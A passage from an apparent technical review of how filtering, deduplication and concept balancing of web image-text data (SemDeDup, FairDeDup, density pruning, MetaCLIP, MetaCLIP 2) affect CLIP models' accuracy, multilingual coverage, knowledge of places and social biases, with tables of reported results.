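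A rough comparison with the unfiltered data separates the effect of the score from that of the language rule. A ViT-L/16 model trained for 33 billion samples on 10 billion pairs in all languages reached 69.1% on ImageNet and 36.1% on identifying the country in Dollar Street photos.

| Change in the data | ImageNet | Dollar Street, finding the country |
|---|---|---|
| From all languages to random English | +6.6 points | −8.6 points |
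| From random English to the top English pairs by CLIP score | +0.4 points | −10.3 points |

By this estimate, the language rule accounted for nearly all of the gain on ImageNet, and both steps removed a large amount of information about places. The figures for the language rule are less certain because the multilingual dataset had twice as many pairs and its text included page titles as well as alt-text. Pouget and colleagues, using a smaller model, found that choosing English over untranslated global data raised the ImageNet score by 3.6 points.

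The classifier's results are harder to interpret. Its selection gave better results than random English data at naming objects in Dollar Street, although Wang and colleagues describe both filters as harmful to cultural diversity. It also nearly halved accuracy on landmarks. The classifier may have rejected captions that consist mostly of place names, which are hard to match to a picture without already knowing the place. Wang and colleagues do not say whether the selection contains only English, so its results may reflect both language and quality.

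The results by income show that a smaller accuracy gap is not necessarily better for poorer households. CLIP filtering narrowed the gap between the richest and poorest homes in Dollar Street from 32.7 to 30.1 points, but only because accuracy fell by 3.4 points for the richest and 0.8 points for the poorest. The classifier widened the gap to 33.9 points while slightly improving accuracy for both groups.

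### Giving rare languages more weight

Seven languages in Wang and colleagues' tests (Bengali, Filipino, Hebrew, Hindi, Māori, Swahili and Telugu) together make up 0.8% of the web pages. The team raised each language's share of the training examples to 1% and drew the other 93% from the original mix.

With 100 billion pairs and a ViT-L/16 model, average retrieval accuracy in these languages rose from 25.0% to 29.9%. It fell from 54.6% to 54.3% in the other languages, and ImageNet accuracy fell from 71.5% to 71.2%. The average score on cultural diversity tests rose by 0.7 points, but it fell slightly with the two smaller datasets.

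The benefit of giving a language more weight in training varied widely. Accuracy at finding the image for a caption rose from 10.4% to 21.8% in Swahili, but only from 0.4% to 3.8% in Māori. Māori accounts for about 0.001% of pages, or roughly a million pairs out of 100 billion. Raising its share to 1% means repeating each pair about 1,000 times, compared with about 22 times for Swahili. Extra weight can partly make up for a language's scarcity, but it cannot replace pairs that were never collected or that a filter removed.

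### What more data did not improve

Training on more data did not reduce gender associations. The largest model labelled randomly selected ImageNet images "male" rather than "female" 86.8% of the time when trained on 1 billion image-text pairs and 86.6% of the time with 100 billion. Its associations between gender and occupations, such as nurse and doctor, did not weaken either.

Wang and colleagues report that more data reduced differences in accuracy between groups, but the evidence for income is weak. When the training data grew from 1 billion to 100 billion pairs, the accuracy gap between the richest and poorest homes narrowed from 32.5 to 29.0 points for the smallest model, widened from 29.7 to 30.4 for the middle one, and barely changed for the largest.

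The gains also did not carry over to PaliGemma, a Google model that combines an image encoder with a language model to write captions and answer questions. Wang and colleagues gave it encoders trained on each of the three datasets and fine-tuned it on a range of tasks. Average scores with 1 billion and 100 billion pairs differed by at most 0.3 points, and scores on the multilingual tasks did not improve consistently. Most of the tasks, such as reading charts and counting objects, do not require knowledge of particular places, so they may not measure what the larger dataset added.

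Filtering for balance may do more to reduce gender associations than adding data. For SigLIP 2, Tschannen and colleagues used filters designed to balance how often each gender appears and which occupations it appears with. The original SigLIP matched random images to "men" rather than "women" about 85.5% of the time, 35.5 points from an even split. For a SigLIP 2 model of the same size, the gap was 7.3 points, though other changes in training may have contributed.

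## Training experiments on deduplication and concept balancing

In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, keeping a random tenth of the pairs hurt performance on rare languages and places, even though their shares of the data did not change. Random selection is as likely to remove the only photograph of a subject as any one of 300,000 copies of a flag. Deduplication and concept balancing remove pairs mainly where there are many similar ones, so a dataset reduced this way might still cover nearly as many subjects.

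### How semantic deduplication works

Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (2023), in *SemDeDup*, look for semantic duplicates, such as copies of a picture with a different crop, border or colour, which LAION's simpler deduplication missed. Their method has four steps:

1. Turn every image into a vector with a trained CLIP model.
2. Sort the vectors into 50,000 clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby vectors around a set of centres.
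3. Within each cluster, calculate the cosine similarity between every two images.
4. Treat images as duplicates if their similarity is above a threshold, and keep only one from each group, the one least similar to the cluster's centre.

Clustering saves computation. Checking each of 440 million images against every other would take about 190,000 trillion comparisons, while checking only within clusters takes fewer than 5 trillion. The method misses duplicates that fall in different clusters, but the team estimated that it found about 95% of all duplicates at a threshold that kept 63% of the data.

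The 440 million pairs, called LAION-440M, came from LAION-2B. Another team had already removed pairs whose caption was very simple or whose image contained the caption. Even so, half of the images had at least one duplicate at a similarity of 0.97. One cluster contained about 307,000 copies of the European Union flag, and another about 318,000 copies of an icon reading "Image not found". Many other duplicates were product photographs from online shops.

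A threshold of 0.97 kept 72% of the pairs, 0.93 kept 63%, and 0.876 kept half. As the threshold falls, the method increasingly removes separate photographs of similar things, such as two golden retrievers in two parks, so some real variety is lost along with the copies.

### How much data deduplication can remove

Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues trained CLIP ViT-B/16 models on deduplicated and random subsets of LAION-440M. Each model made 32 passes over its subset, so halving the number of image-text pairs also halved the amount of training.

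| Pairs kept | ImageNet, deduplicated | ImageNet, random | Shifted tests, deduplicated | Shifted tests, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 68.7% | 68.7% | 55.9% | 55.9% |
| 80% | 68.8% | 68.3% | 55.8% | 55.1% |
| 63% (random: 60%) | 68.7% | 66.1% | 56.1% | 53.4% |
| 50% | 68.3% | – | 55.9% | – |
| 40% | 66.9% | 64.8% | 55.2% | 51.7% |
| 20% | 60.2% | 58.9% | 51.2% | 46.3% |

Removing 37% of the pairs barely reduced accuracy, and removing half reduced it by 0.5 points on ImageNet. Part of that loss came from the shorter training. When training was extended to match the number of samples the full-data model had processed, the model trained on the deduplicated half reached 68.9%, and one trained on 40% of the pairs reached 68.4%. Finding the duplicates took less than 1% of the computing time needed to train on the full dataset.

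Deduplication had a larger advantage over random selection on shifted images than on ImageNet. With 20% of the pairs, it led by 1.4 points on ImageNet and 4.9 points on the shifted tests. The deduplicated model scored 60.2% on ImageNet, and a line fitted to the random subsets' results predicts 47.5% on the shifted tests for a model with that score. Its actual result was about 3.7 points higher. With 40% of the pairs, the deduplicated model was about 1.2 points above the line. Most of the filters in DataComp showed no such gain in effective robustness. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the pattern suggests that deduplication preserves variety that random selection loses.

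In Country211, another of the tests, a model must name the country where a photograph was taken. Accuracy fell from 19.0% with all the data to 18.3% with the deduplicated half and 14.2% with the deduplicated fifth. Random subsets gave lower accuracy, at 16.8% with 60% of the pairs and 12.9% with 20%. Deduplication therefore seems to reduce a model's knowledge of places, but less than random selection does. Results on some tests are too erratic to interpret this way. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, accuracy was 33.2% with all the data, 48.6% with 63% of it and 22.9% with half.

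The savings are smaller on less carefully selected data. On 233 million LAION pairs without the extra caption filtering, keeping 55% lowered ImageNet accuracy from 64.6% to 63.6%, compared with 61.3% for a random subset. Mayilvahanan and colleagues reproduced the main result with their own version of the method, cutting 377 million LAION pairs to 199 million with a negligible drop in performance.

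Developers still use the method. *IronViT* (2026), which describes a general-purpose image model, applies it with a threshold of 0.85. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes a video version that removed about 30% of the training data and kept the highest-resolution copy of each clip.

SemDeDup ignores captions, which could matter in multilingual data. If a photograph of a lamp appears on an English, a Turkish and a Swahili shopping site, the method keeps only one of the three captions. The LAION experiments used English captions, so they cannot show how much this would harm the smaller languages.

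### Which copy to keep

ImageNet accuracy hardly depends on which duplicate a developer keeps. Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues got 66.9% by keeping the image farthest from the cluster's centre, 66.9% by keeping a random one, and 66.7% by keeping the nearest. Developers can therefore base the choice on another goal, such as representing more groups of people.

In *FairDeDup*, Slyman, Lee and colleagues (2024) first used ordinary deduplication to remove half of the 375 million LAION-400M pairs that were still available, and trained a CLIP ViT-B/16 model on the rest. Its scores on six standard tests differed by at most 0.4 points from those of a model trained on all the pairs. They then compared how the models treat different groups of people.

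One comparison used FACET, a set of photographs of people in 52 classes, such as occupations. For each class, the researchers calculated how often a model recognised members of two groups and took the difference. The other used FairFace, a set of labelled faces. They searched it with descriptions such as "A photo of a smart person" and compared each group's share of the top 1,000 results with its share of the faces:

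$$\text{skew}=\ln\left(\frac{\text{share of the results}}{\text{share of the dataset}}\right)$$

The table gives the skew of the most over-represented group, averaged over 240 descriptions. Lower values are better. For example, a group that makes up 50% of the faces but 58% of the results has a skew of 0.15.

| Measure | All data | SemDeDup | FairDeDup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap, masculine and feminine | 10.4 points | 11.3 points | 10.9 points |
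| Largest gap, masculine and feminine | 30.3 points | 34.6 points | 29.8 points |
| Average gap, lighter and darker skin | 10.0 points | 11.2 points | 10.5 points |
| Average gap, middle-aged and younger | 6.3 points | 5.9 points | 7.5 points |
| Average gap, middle-aged and older | 9.8 points | 9.6 points | 8.7 points |
| Skew by gender | 0.123 | 0.153 | 0.125 |
| Skew by race | 0.432 | 0.401 | 0.372 |
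| Skew by age | 0.241 | 0.224 | 0.296 |

SemDeDup made every gender measure worse and had mixed effects on skin tone, race and age. Most average gaps changed by about one point or less, which could be chance because the comparison uses one model per dataset. Gender skew increased more in relative terms.

To test whether deduplication removes some groups more than others, Slyman and colleagues applied it to the FACET images themselves, using ten clusterings. The share of people labelled as something other than masculine fell from 32.9% to 31.9%, which implies that images of masculine people survived about 1.05 times as often as the rest. In the CommonPool audit, faces labelled male passed the CLIP-score filter 1.15 times as often as those labelled female, so deduplication seems to have the smaller effect, although the two datasets are very different. One possible cause is that CLIP gives similar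 vectors to images of people from groups it has learned less about, which would make separate photographs look like copies.

FairDeDup changes only which image is kept from each set of duplicates. The developer writes descriptions of the groups to protect, and CLIP's text encoder turns them into vectors. FairDeDup used 110 descriptions that combined age, gender, skin tone, race and ethnicity. Within each cluster, the algorithm tracks how well the images kept so far match each description on average. From the next set of duplicates, it keeps the image closest to the description with the lowest average match.

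On the FACET images, FairDeDup restored more than a third of the share that people not labelled masculine had lost under SemDeDup. The model trained on the FairDeDup selection also had smaller gender, skin-tone and race disparities than the SemDeDup model, but it did worse on two age measures. FairDeDup processes each cluster separately, so it cannot rebalance male and female dancers if k-means puts them in different clusters. It also relies on CLIP's associations between words and appearance, which may be wrong for the groups the method is meant to protect.

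### Pruning crowded clusters

A common subject stays common after deduplication if its photographs differ enough. In *Effective pruning of web-scale datasets based on complexity of concept clusters*, Abbas, Rusak and colleagues (2024) therefore developed density-based pruning, which removes more pairs from clusters whose images are alike. The method starts with deduplicated data because copies would otherwise dominate the clusters.

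The researchers computed image vectors with DINOv2, a model trained on images without captions, and sorted them into 500 clusters. For each cluster *j*, they measured the average distance from its images to its centre (*d*_intra) and the average distance from its centre to the 20 nearest other centres (*d*_inter). The product of the two is the cluster's complexity, *C*ⱼ, which determines its share of the final dataset:

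$$C_j=d_{\text{inter},j}\cdot d_{\text{intra},j},\qquad P_j=\frac{e^{C_j/0.1}}{\sum_i e^{C_i/0.1}}$$

For a final dataset of *N* pairs, the target for the cluster is *P*ⱼ*N*. If a cluster has fewer pairs than its target, the algorithm spreads the shortfall across the other clusters. Within each cluster it keeps the images farthest from the centre, which are the least typical.

Suppose a dataset has two clusters, with 5,000 pictures of wristwatches and 700 of street markets, and the developer wants to keep 1,000 pictures. The watches look much alike and both their distances are 0.2, so their complexity is 0.04. The markets vary more and both their distances are 0.5, so their complexity is 0.25. The formula gives the watches 11% of the places (109 pictures) and the markets 89% (891). There are only 700 market pictures, so the algorithm keeps all of them and 300 watches, which reduces the watches'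 share of the dataset from 88% to 30%.

Abbas, Rusak and colleagues applied the method to LAION-440M and trained CLIP ViT-B/32 models on the resulting datasets. Stanford Cars tests whether a classifier can tell cars apart by make and model.

| Data | Pairs (millions) | Samples seen (billions) | ImageNet | Shifted tests | Stanford Cars | Dollar Street | GeoDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 440 | 12.7 | 64.1% | 50.1% | 74.7% | 58.4% | 86.0% |
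| Deduplicated | 277 | 8.8 | 64.3% | 50.7% | 75.4% | 56.4% | 84.8% |
| Deduplicated, then top CLIP scores | 222 | 7.1 | 61.6% | 48.6% | 73.8% | 55.8% | 84.0% |
| Deduplicated, then density-pruned | 222 | 7.1 | 65.2% | 51.2% | 74.4% | 57.9% | 84.7% |
| Deduplicated, then density-pruned | 166 | 5.3 | 65.5% | 50.9% | 66.4% | 55.4% | 84.2% |
| Deduplicated, then density-pruned | 112 | 3.6 | 64.1% | 49.8% | 55.1% | 57.5% | 84.7% |

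The last model matched the first model's ImageNet accuracy with a quarter as many pairs and 28% as much training. At 222 million pairs, density pruning beat a further round of CLIP-score filtering by 3.5 points. This fits Maini and colleagues' finding that a second round of filtering brings no benefit on LAION.

The ImageNet results do not reflect large losses on other tasks. Accuracy on Stanford Cars fell by nearly 20 points between the first model and the last, and the average over DataComp's 38 tasks fell from 53.0% to 49.8%. Accuracy on MNIST dropped at every step, from 37.2% to 9.2%. Pictures of cars probably form dense clusters, from which the method keeps few pairs, but a model needs many similar pictures to learn small differences between cars. Shorter training may explain part of the loss, but training longer on the 166 million pairs raised the averages for ImageNet, its shifted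 versions, retrieval and a varied set of other tasks by less than one point each.

Every reduced dataset also scored lower than the full one on both geographical tests, by 0.5 to 3.0 points on Dollar Street and 1.2 to 2.0 points on GeoDE. Each score comes from a single run, and the scores do not fall steadily with dataset size, so the individual differences are uncertain. On GeoDE, most of the loss had already appeared after deduplication.

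LAION had already filtered these pairs by CLIP score. On DataComp's 128 million unfiltered pairs, deduplication and density pruning alone gave 20.2% on ImageNet, compared with 17.6% for the whole pool. Adding a CLIP-score filter between the two steps raised this to 33.4%. The trend among DataComp's unfiltered models predicts 27.6% on the shifted tests at that ImageNet accuracy, but this model reached 24.7%. A stricter CLIP-score threshold lowered ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points but raised accuracy on the shifted tests by 1.0. With either threshold, the model beat DataComp's combined filter by one to three points on Dollar Street and GeoDE. On a raw pool, removing pairs with mismatched captions therefore matters more than spreading the images evenly, but the two work well together.

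### Limiting common concepts

Clusters depend on which images an encoder treats as similar. A developer can avoid using an encoder by balancing the words in the captions instead. Xu, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying CLIP Data*, describe how MetaCLIP does this:

1. Rebuild OpenAI's list of about 500,000 concepts from the English Wikipedia and WordNet, a dictionary organised by meaning.
2. Find every concept that appears in each caption, and discard captions that contain none.
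3. Count the captions that contain each concept.
4. Keep all the pairs for concepts with fewer than 20,000 matches, and sample the more common concepts down to about 20,000 each.

A caption often contains several concepts, so the algorithm gives each concept *e* with *c*ₑ matches its own probability and keeps a pair if it draws at least one of the caption's concepts:

$$p_e=\min\left(1,\frac{20{,}000}{c_e}\right),\qquad P(\text{kept})=1-\prod_{e}(1-p_e)$$

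In the pool that Xu and colleagues used, "photo" had 54 million matches, so its sampling probability is about 1 in 2,700. Suppose "dog" has 4 million matches and "hurdy-gurdy" has 900.

| Caption | Probability from the subject | Probability from "photo" | Chance of keeping the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog photo" | 0.5% | 0.04% | 0.54% |
| "hurdy-gurdy photo" | 100% | 0.04% | 100% |

Balancing keeps about 540 of every 100,000 pairs captioned "dog photo" and every pair whose caption mentions a hurdy-gurdy. This reduces the ratio of dog captions to hurdy-gurdy captions from more than 4,000 to one to about 22 to one, not counting dog captions kept because of another word. For instance, a dog caption that also names a rare breed is always kept. The limit is therefore soft, and it favours captions with uncommon details.

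The raw match counts were uneven. Only 16,000 concepts, or 3.2% of the list, had more than 20,000 matches, but they accounted for 94.5% of all matches. Many of the most frequent were words such as "of" and "in". Another 114,000 concepts had no matches, so balancing could not add examples of them.

To measure the effect of each step, the team trained CLIP ViT-B/32 models on different selections with 12.8 billion samples seen.

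| Training data | Pairs | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs in all languages | 1.1 billion | 54.1% |
| Random English pairs | 400 million | 57.4% |
| Captions that match the list, not balanced | 400 million | 60.8% |
| Captions that match the list, balanced | 400 million | 65.5% |
| LAION-400M | 400 million | 60.0% |
| OpenAI's CLIP data | 400 million | 63.4% |

Balancing added 4.7 points without changing the number of pairs or the amount of training, and MetaCLIP beat LAION-400M without using a CLIP model for scoring. This is some of the clearest evidence that changing the mix of content can improve a model. Balance between concepts may not be the only cause, however, because a caption with more concepts is more likely to be drawn, so the selection also contains more detailed captions.

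ImageNet also suits MetaCLIP's method unusually well. ImageNet's classes come from WordNet, and MetaCLIP's list includes all of WordNet's concepts, so the method keeps more common concepts from crowding out the rarer ImageNet classes. Models tend to be more accurate on concepts that appear more often in their training data, so a model could become less accurate on subjects missing from the list without any change in its ImageNet score.

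Results from satellite imagery also raise doubts about whether balance itself produces the gains. *Less Is More* (2026) tests a method that selects 1% of a satellite image archive. Models trained on this selection beat those trained on the full archive and those trained on a SemDeDup selection in nearly every test. Yet the selection roughly kept the archive's mix of climates, soils and land cover, apart from a few classes such as tree cover, which fell from 32% to 20%. The paper suggests that the benefit came mostly from choosing better images within each class. The finding may not carry over to CLIP, because these images have no captions and cover a narrow subject. Still, it is a reason to compare balanced data with data that is selected just as carefully but keeps the original proportions.

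### A separate limit for each language

The original MetaCLIP covers only English. *MetaCLIP 2* (Chuang, Li and colleagues, 2025) extended it to more than 300 languages, with separate concept lists from each language's Wikipedia and from WordNets in 31 languages. Software identifies the language of each caption, then searches the caption for concepts from that language's list. Separate lists prevent confusion between words spelled the same in different languages, such as "mit", which means "with" in German and usually refers to a university in English.

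A single limit would not work for languages with different amounts of data. The MetaCLIP team raised the limit from 20,000 to 170,000 for its 2.5 billion English pairs. In a language whose most common word appears in 90,000 captions, that higher limit would remove nothing, and common words would dominate the data. Chuang and colleagues therefore chose each language's limit so that concepts below it supply the same share of matches in every language, about 6%.

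For a language with 10 million matches, the algorithm adds up the matches, starting with the rarest concepts, until it reaches 600,000. If the concept at that point has 3,000 matches, that number becomes the limit, and each match for a word with 90,000 matches has a 1 in 30 chance of being selected. This balances concepts within a language but does not make the languages equal in size. Wang and colleagues gave seven rare languages a fixed share of the training examples, which meant repeating pairs in those languages.

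The team tested the changes one at a time with ViT-B/32 models, keeping the number of samples seen constant. Babel-ImageNet is ImageNet with its class names translated into 280 languages. The last column shows how often a model found the right caption for an image in Crossmodal-3600.

| Concept list | Captions | Limit | ImageNet | Babel-ImageNet | Crossmodal-3600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | English | 67.5% | – | – |
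| English | All languages | English | 66.9% | – | – |
| All languages, merged | All languages | One for all | 62.1% | 31.2% | 49.7% |
| One per language | All languages | English limit for all | 61.1% | 31.5% | 49.4% |
| One per language | All languages | One per language | 64.7% | 31.5% | 50.0% |

Setting a limit for each language recovered 3.6 of the 6.4 points lost in ImageNet accuracy but hardly changed the multilingual scores. This is probably because the lower limits removed many pairs from other languages, so English supplied more of the fixed number of training samples. If so, the other languages did about as well with fewer samples, and English gained the most from balancing them.

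### The model size at which English stops suffering

English made up about 44% of the worldwide data. With the same total number of samples, a model trained on all languages sees less than half as many English pairs as one trained only on English. Chuang and colleagues therefore multiplied the samples seen by 2.3, from 13 billion to 29 billion, to keep the number of English pairs about the same. They compared two model sizes, ViT-L/14 and the larger ViT-H/14.

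| Model | Data | Samples seen (billions) | ImageNet | Babel-ImageNet | Crossmodal-3600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | English | 13 | 79.5% | – | – |
| ViT-L/14 | All languages | 29 | 78.8% | 44.2% | 58.2% |
| ViT-H/14 | English | 13 | 80.4% | – | – |
| ViT-H/14 | Non-English | 17 | 71.4% | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| ViT-H/14 | All languages | 13 | 79.5% | 47.1% | 62.6% |
| ViT-H/14 | All languages | 29 | 81.3% | 50.2% | 64.3% |

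Adding other languages lowered English accuracy by 0.7 points in the smaller model and raised it by 0.9 in the larger one. The average over 37 of DataComp's tasks also fell in the smaller model, from 66.0% to 63.5%, and rose in the larger one, from 68.7% to 69.6%. This is consistent with the theory of Mohri and colleagues, in which a small model can fit only some of its training content while a large one can fit all of it. English data also helped the other languages, as the model trained on all languages with 29 billion samples beat the non-English model on both multilingual tests.

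The larger model's gain in English depended on the extra training too. With 13 billion samples, the multilingual ViT-H/14 model was 0.9 points behind the English one on ImageNet. The main comparison has no English model trained on 29 billion samples, so it does not show whether English data alone would give better ImageNet results with the same amount of training. It does show that a large model can learn from other languages without losing accuracy in English, if the developer trains it for longer.

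For ViT-H/14, the case for the multilingual data is stronger on tests of places, because the improvement there does not depend on longer training.

| Data | Samples seen (billions) | Google Landmarks | Dollar Street | GeoDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 13 | 52.8% | 37.2% | 93.4% |
| Non-English | 17 | 68.6% | 35.7% | 91.7% |
| All languages | 13 | 65.8% | 37.2% | 94.3% |
| All languages | 29 | 69.0% | 37.9% | 93.4% |

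With 13 billion samples, switching from English captions to captions in all languages raised accuracy on landmarks by 13 points. It made no difference on Dollar Street and added 0.9 points on GeoDE, but this gain disappeared with longer training. Pouget and colleagues found a similar contrast between landmarks and household objects. A model can learn a landmark's name only from captions about it, and many of those captions are in local languages. A stove has the same English name everywhere, so an English dataset that includes enough kinds of stove may already teach a model most of what these tests require.

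Other multilingual models show different trade-offs between English and multilingual accuracy. SigLIP 2, trained mostly on English data, scored 83.2% on ImageNet but only 40.8% on Babel-ImageNet. An earlier multilingual SigLIP scored 80.6% and 46.4%. MetaCLIP 2 scored highest of the three on Babel-ImageNet, at 50.2%, and between the other two on ImageNet. The models differ in training methods, image resolution and source data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of balancing.

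## Statistical comparisons across released models

Training a new model for every version of a dataset is expensive, so researchers can instead use models that other teams have already released. They measure what the training data contain and how the models behave, then look for correlations. One study can cover dozens of models this way. But the models differ in many ways besides their data, so a correlation can't show that a filter caused a difference.

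### Counting concepts in images and captions

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, asked how a model's accuracy on a concept depends on how often the concept appears in its training data. They took 4,029 concepts from 27 test sets, such as ImageNet's class names and the nouns in COCO's captions, and counted them in five datasets: the original Conceptual Captions (CC-3M), CC-12M, YFCC-15M, LAION-400M and LAION-Aesthetics. The count had three steps:

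1. Reduce the words in every caption to their dictionary forms and record which captions contain each concept.
2. Run an image-tagging model, RAM++, on every image to detect which concepts it shows.
3. Count the pairs in which both the caption and the image contain the concept.

According to these lists, the image and caption had no concept in common in 5.3% of pairs in LAION-400M, which LAION had filtered by CLIP score, and in 36.5% of pairs in YFCC-15M, whose Flickr captions had no comparable quality filter. When the researchers checked 200 pairs from each dataset by hand, they judged 7% and 40.5% to be mismatched, respectively.

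Largely the same concepts were common across the datasets, even though their sources and filters differed. Correlations between the datasets' concept counts ranged from 0.63 to 0.97. In every dataset, more than two thirds of the concepts were very rare relative to the dataset's size.

### Accuracy and the logarithm of frequency

Udandarao and colleagues compared the counts with the results of 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators. For the CLIP models, accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of a concept's frequency, so each tenfold increase in matching pairs came with about the same gain in percentage points. The pattern held for classification and retrieval, and for counts based only on images or only on captions.

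The table gives average classification accuracy for three of the CLIP models.

| Matching pairs in the training data | CC-12M, ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M, ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.5% | 51.8% | 60.4% |
| 1–10 | 25.6% | 52.1% | 58.9% |
| 10–100 | 32.1% | 57.1% | 62.4% |
| 100–1,000 | 45.7% | 61.3% | 67.6% |
| 1,000–10,000 | 57.1% | 70.7% | 76.7% |

Surprisingly, the first row shows that the LAION models correctly classified more than half of the images of concepts that apparently never occurred in their data. Many of these concepts may have been present after all, because Udandarao and colleagues set the image tagger to avoid false matches, which made it miss some real ones. The models may also have generalised from related concepts. The table can't distinguish between these explanations, so it doesn't support the strongest reading of the paper's title, that CLIP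 recognises only what it has already seen.

Accuracy on a concept also depends on more than its number of matching pairs. With the same ViT-B/16 architecture, accuracy was higher for concepts with fewer than ten matches in LAION-400M than for concepts with hundreds of matches in CC-12M. LAION-400M is more than 30 times larger, and what a model learns from other images probably helps with rare concepts.

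The main measure for the image generators was an automatic aesthetic score, which is weak evidence of whether a picture shows the right thing. In a small but more informative study, six volunteers compared Stable Diffusion's portraits of 360 public figures with reference photographs. The likenesses improved with the logarithm of the number of captions naming the person.

Very common concepts sometimes fell below the trend. Many have ambiguous names, such as "watch" and "bear", or cover a wide range of images, as "dog" does. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) also found low accuracy for some frequent ImageNet classes.

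### Controls for similar images

Models could score higher on common concepts only because a dataset with more pictures of something is more likely to include one that closely resembles a test image. To check this, Udandarao and colleagues started with 200 million deduplicated LAION pairs and removed the 50 million whose images were most similar to ImageNet's validation images. A model trained on the remaining 150 million was substantially less accurate, but its accuracy still rose with the logarithm of concept frequency. The control is probably weaker for the other 16 classification tests, because the researchers chose the images to remove by their similarity to ImageNet.

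The pattern also appeared in models trained on 30 million computer-generated images and captions, which had a different distribution of concepts from web data.

These controls don't rule out every other explanation, because the analysis compares different concepts rather than the same concept at different frequencies. People may photograph and name distinctive objects more often, and such objects could be easier to recognise at any frequency. The 2026 sampling study is more direct evidence because it changed how often a model saw rare concepts in LAION-400M. The model that saw them more often beat a baseline on rare concepts after seeing half as many samples, and did almost as well on common ones.

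### What a tenfold cut would imply

The relation gives a rough prediction of what happens when a filter removes examples of a concept. If *f* is the number of matching pairs, then

$$\text{accuracy}\approx a+b\log_{10}f$$

where *b* is the gain for each tenfold increase. Averaged over the last four rows of the table, *b* is about 6.2 points for the LAION-400M ViT-B/16 model and 10.5 points for the CC-12M model. A filter that keeps a share *p* of the matching pairs changes the predicted accuracy by *b* log₁₀ *p*.

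| Share of matching pairs kept | LAION-400M | CC-12M |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −3.2 points | −5.5 points |
| 10% | −6.2 points | −10.5 points |
| 1% | −12.4 points | −21.0 points |

Suppose LAION-400M has 5,000 matching pairs for hurdy-gurdies and a filter keeps 500. The fitted line predicts that accuracy will fall by 6.2 points. The averages in the earlier table suggest a fall of 9.4 points, because accuracy rises more steeply between the two corresponding rows than along the fitted line.

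This is an extrapolation, since Udandarao and colleagues did not filter any data to test it, and filtering also changes how clean the remaining examples are. The counts include only pairs in which both the caption and the image contain the concept, so removing mismatched captions need not reduce them. For example, 5,000 captions might mention a hurdy-gurdy although only 1,000 of the images show one. If a filter keeps 500 of these pairs, and 450 of those match, the number of captions that mention the instrument falls by 90% but the number of matching pairs falls by only 55%. The predicted loss is then about 2 points.

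Better data on other subjects could also offset the loss. In DataComp's largest experiment, the combined filter raised ImageNet accuracy by 6.9 points, slightly more than the predicted loss from a tenfold cut. The prediction is most worrying for concepts the teacher model recognises poorly, because the filter may discard accurate pairs showing them.

### Rare concepts in strictly filtered datasets

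Results on rare concepts show why a lower count does not always mean lower accuracy. Udandarao and colleagues built a test called "Let It Wag!" from 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog, the wormsnake and several aircraft. They collected 130,000 new images and tested 40 CLIP models on them. The results below are for ViT-B/16 models.

| Training data | ImageNet | Rare concepts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
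| LAION-400M | 67.0% | 39.1% | 27.9 points |
| OpenAI's CLIP data | 68.3% | 37.9% | 30.5 points |
| LAION-2B | 70.2% | 44.2% | 26.0 points |
| MetaCLIP, 400 million pairs | 70.8% | 46.5% | 24.3 points |
| DataComp-1B | 73.5% | 52.9% | 20.6 points |
| DFN | 76.2% | 56.6% | 19.7 points |
| WebLI | 78.5% | 54.6% | 23.9 points |

DataComp-1B and DFN were strictly filtered, yet models trained on them had the smallest performance gaps between ImageNet and the rare concepts. If the filters removed many useful examples of these concepts, the benefits of cleaner data outweighed the loss.

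But this test covers only some kinds of rare concept. Its concepts come from existing test sets and include ImageNet classes such as the Irish wolfhound and the letter opener. DataComp-1B's image filter favours pictures similar to ImageNet's, and the DFN team fine-tuned its best filter on ImageNet. A local dish or household object missing from these test sets could be just as rare without benefiting from either filter.

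### Unusual combinations of common things

Counting single concepts also misses the loss of particular combinations. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, measured how often pairs of words appear together in LAION-400M's captions, compared with what chance would predict:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(a,b)=\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

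The score, pointwise mutual information, adjusts for how common each word is. It is zero if two words occur together as often as chance predicts and negative if they do so less often.

Qu and Xie generated 200,000 images that each combine an ImageNet object with something else. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M was 14 points more accurate on the 5% of images with the most typical combinations than on the 5% with the least typical. A larger model reduced the gap only slightly. Unusual generated images might be harder to interpret, so Qu and Xie also pasted small pictures of other objects onto real ImageNet photographs. Accuracy was again lower, with a gap of 10 points, when the two objects rarely appeared together in the captions.

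A filter could therefore leave plenty of stoves and gardens in a dataset but remove most examples of stoves in gardens. Counts of single concepts would not reveal this loss. Qu and Xie did not test filters.

### Social associations in 131 models

The choice of training data also predicts which social associations a model learns. In *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) studied 131 CLIP models with 55 architectures and 26 training datasets. They used 26 tests of whether a model associates one group more closely than another with pleasant words or images.

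For an item *w*, such as a photograph of a face, let *s*(*w*) be its average cosine similarity to pleasant items minus its average similarity to unpleasant ones. The effect size for groups *X* and *Y* is

$$d=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x\in X}s(x)-\operatorname{mean}_{y\in Y}s(y)}{\operatorname{sd}_{w\in X\cup Y}s(w)}$$

A positive *d* means that the model favours the group that people tend to favour in psychological studies. A regression estimated how *d* varies with the training data, adjusting for architecture, model size and dataset size. The table compares the main groups of datasets with CC-12M, which replaces people's names with a general label.

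| Training data | Difference in *d* from CC-12M | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| DFN | 0.61 | 0.38 to 0.84 |
| CommonPool | 0.40 | 0.19 to 0.61 |
| WebLI | 0.39 | 0.15 to 0.63 |
| DataComp | 0.36 | 0.15 to 0.57 |
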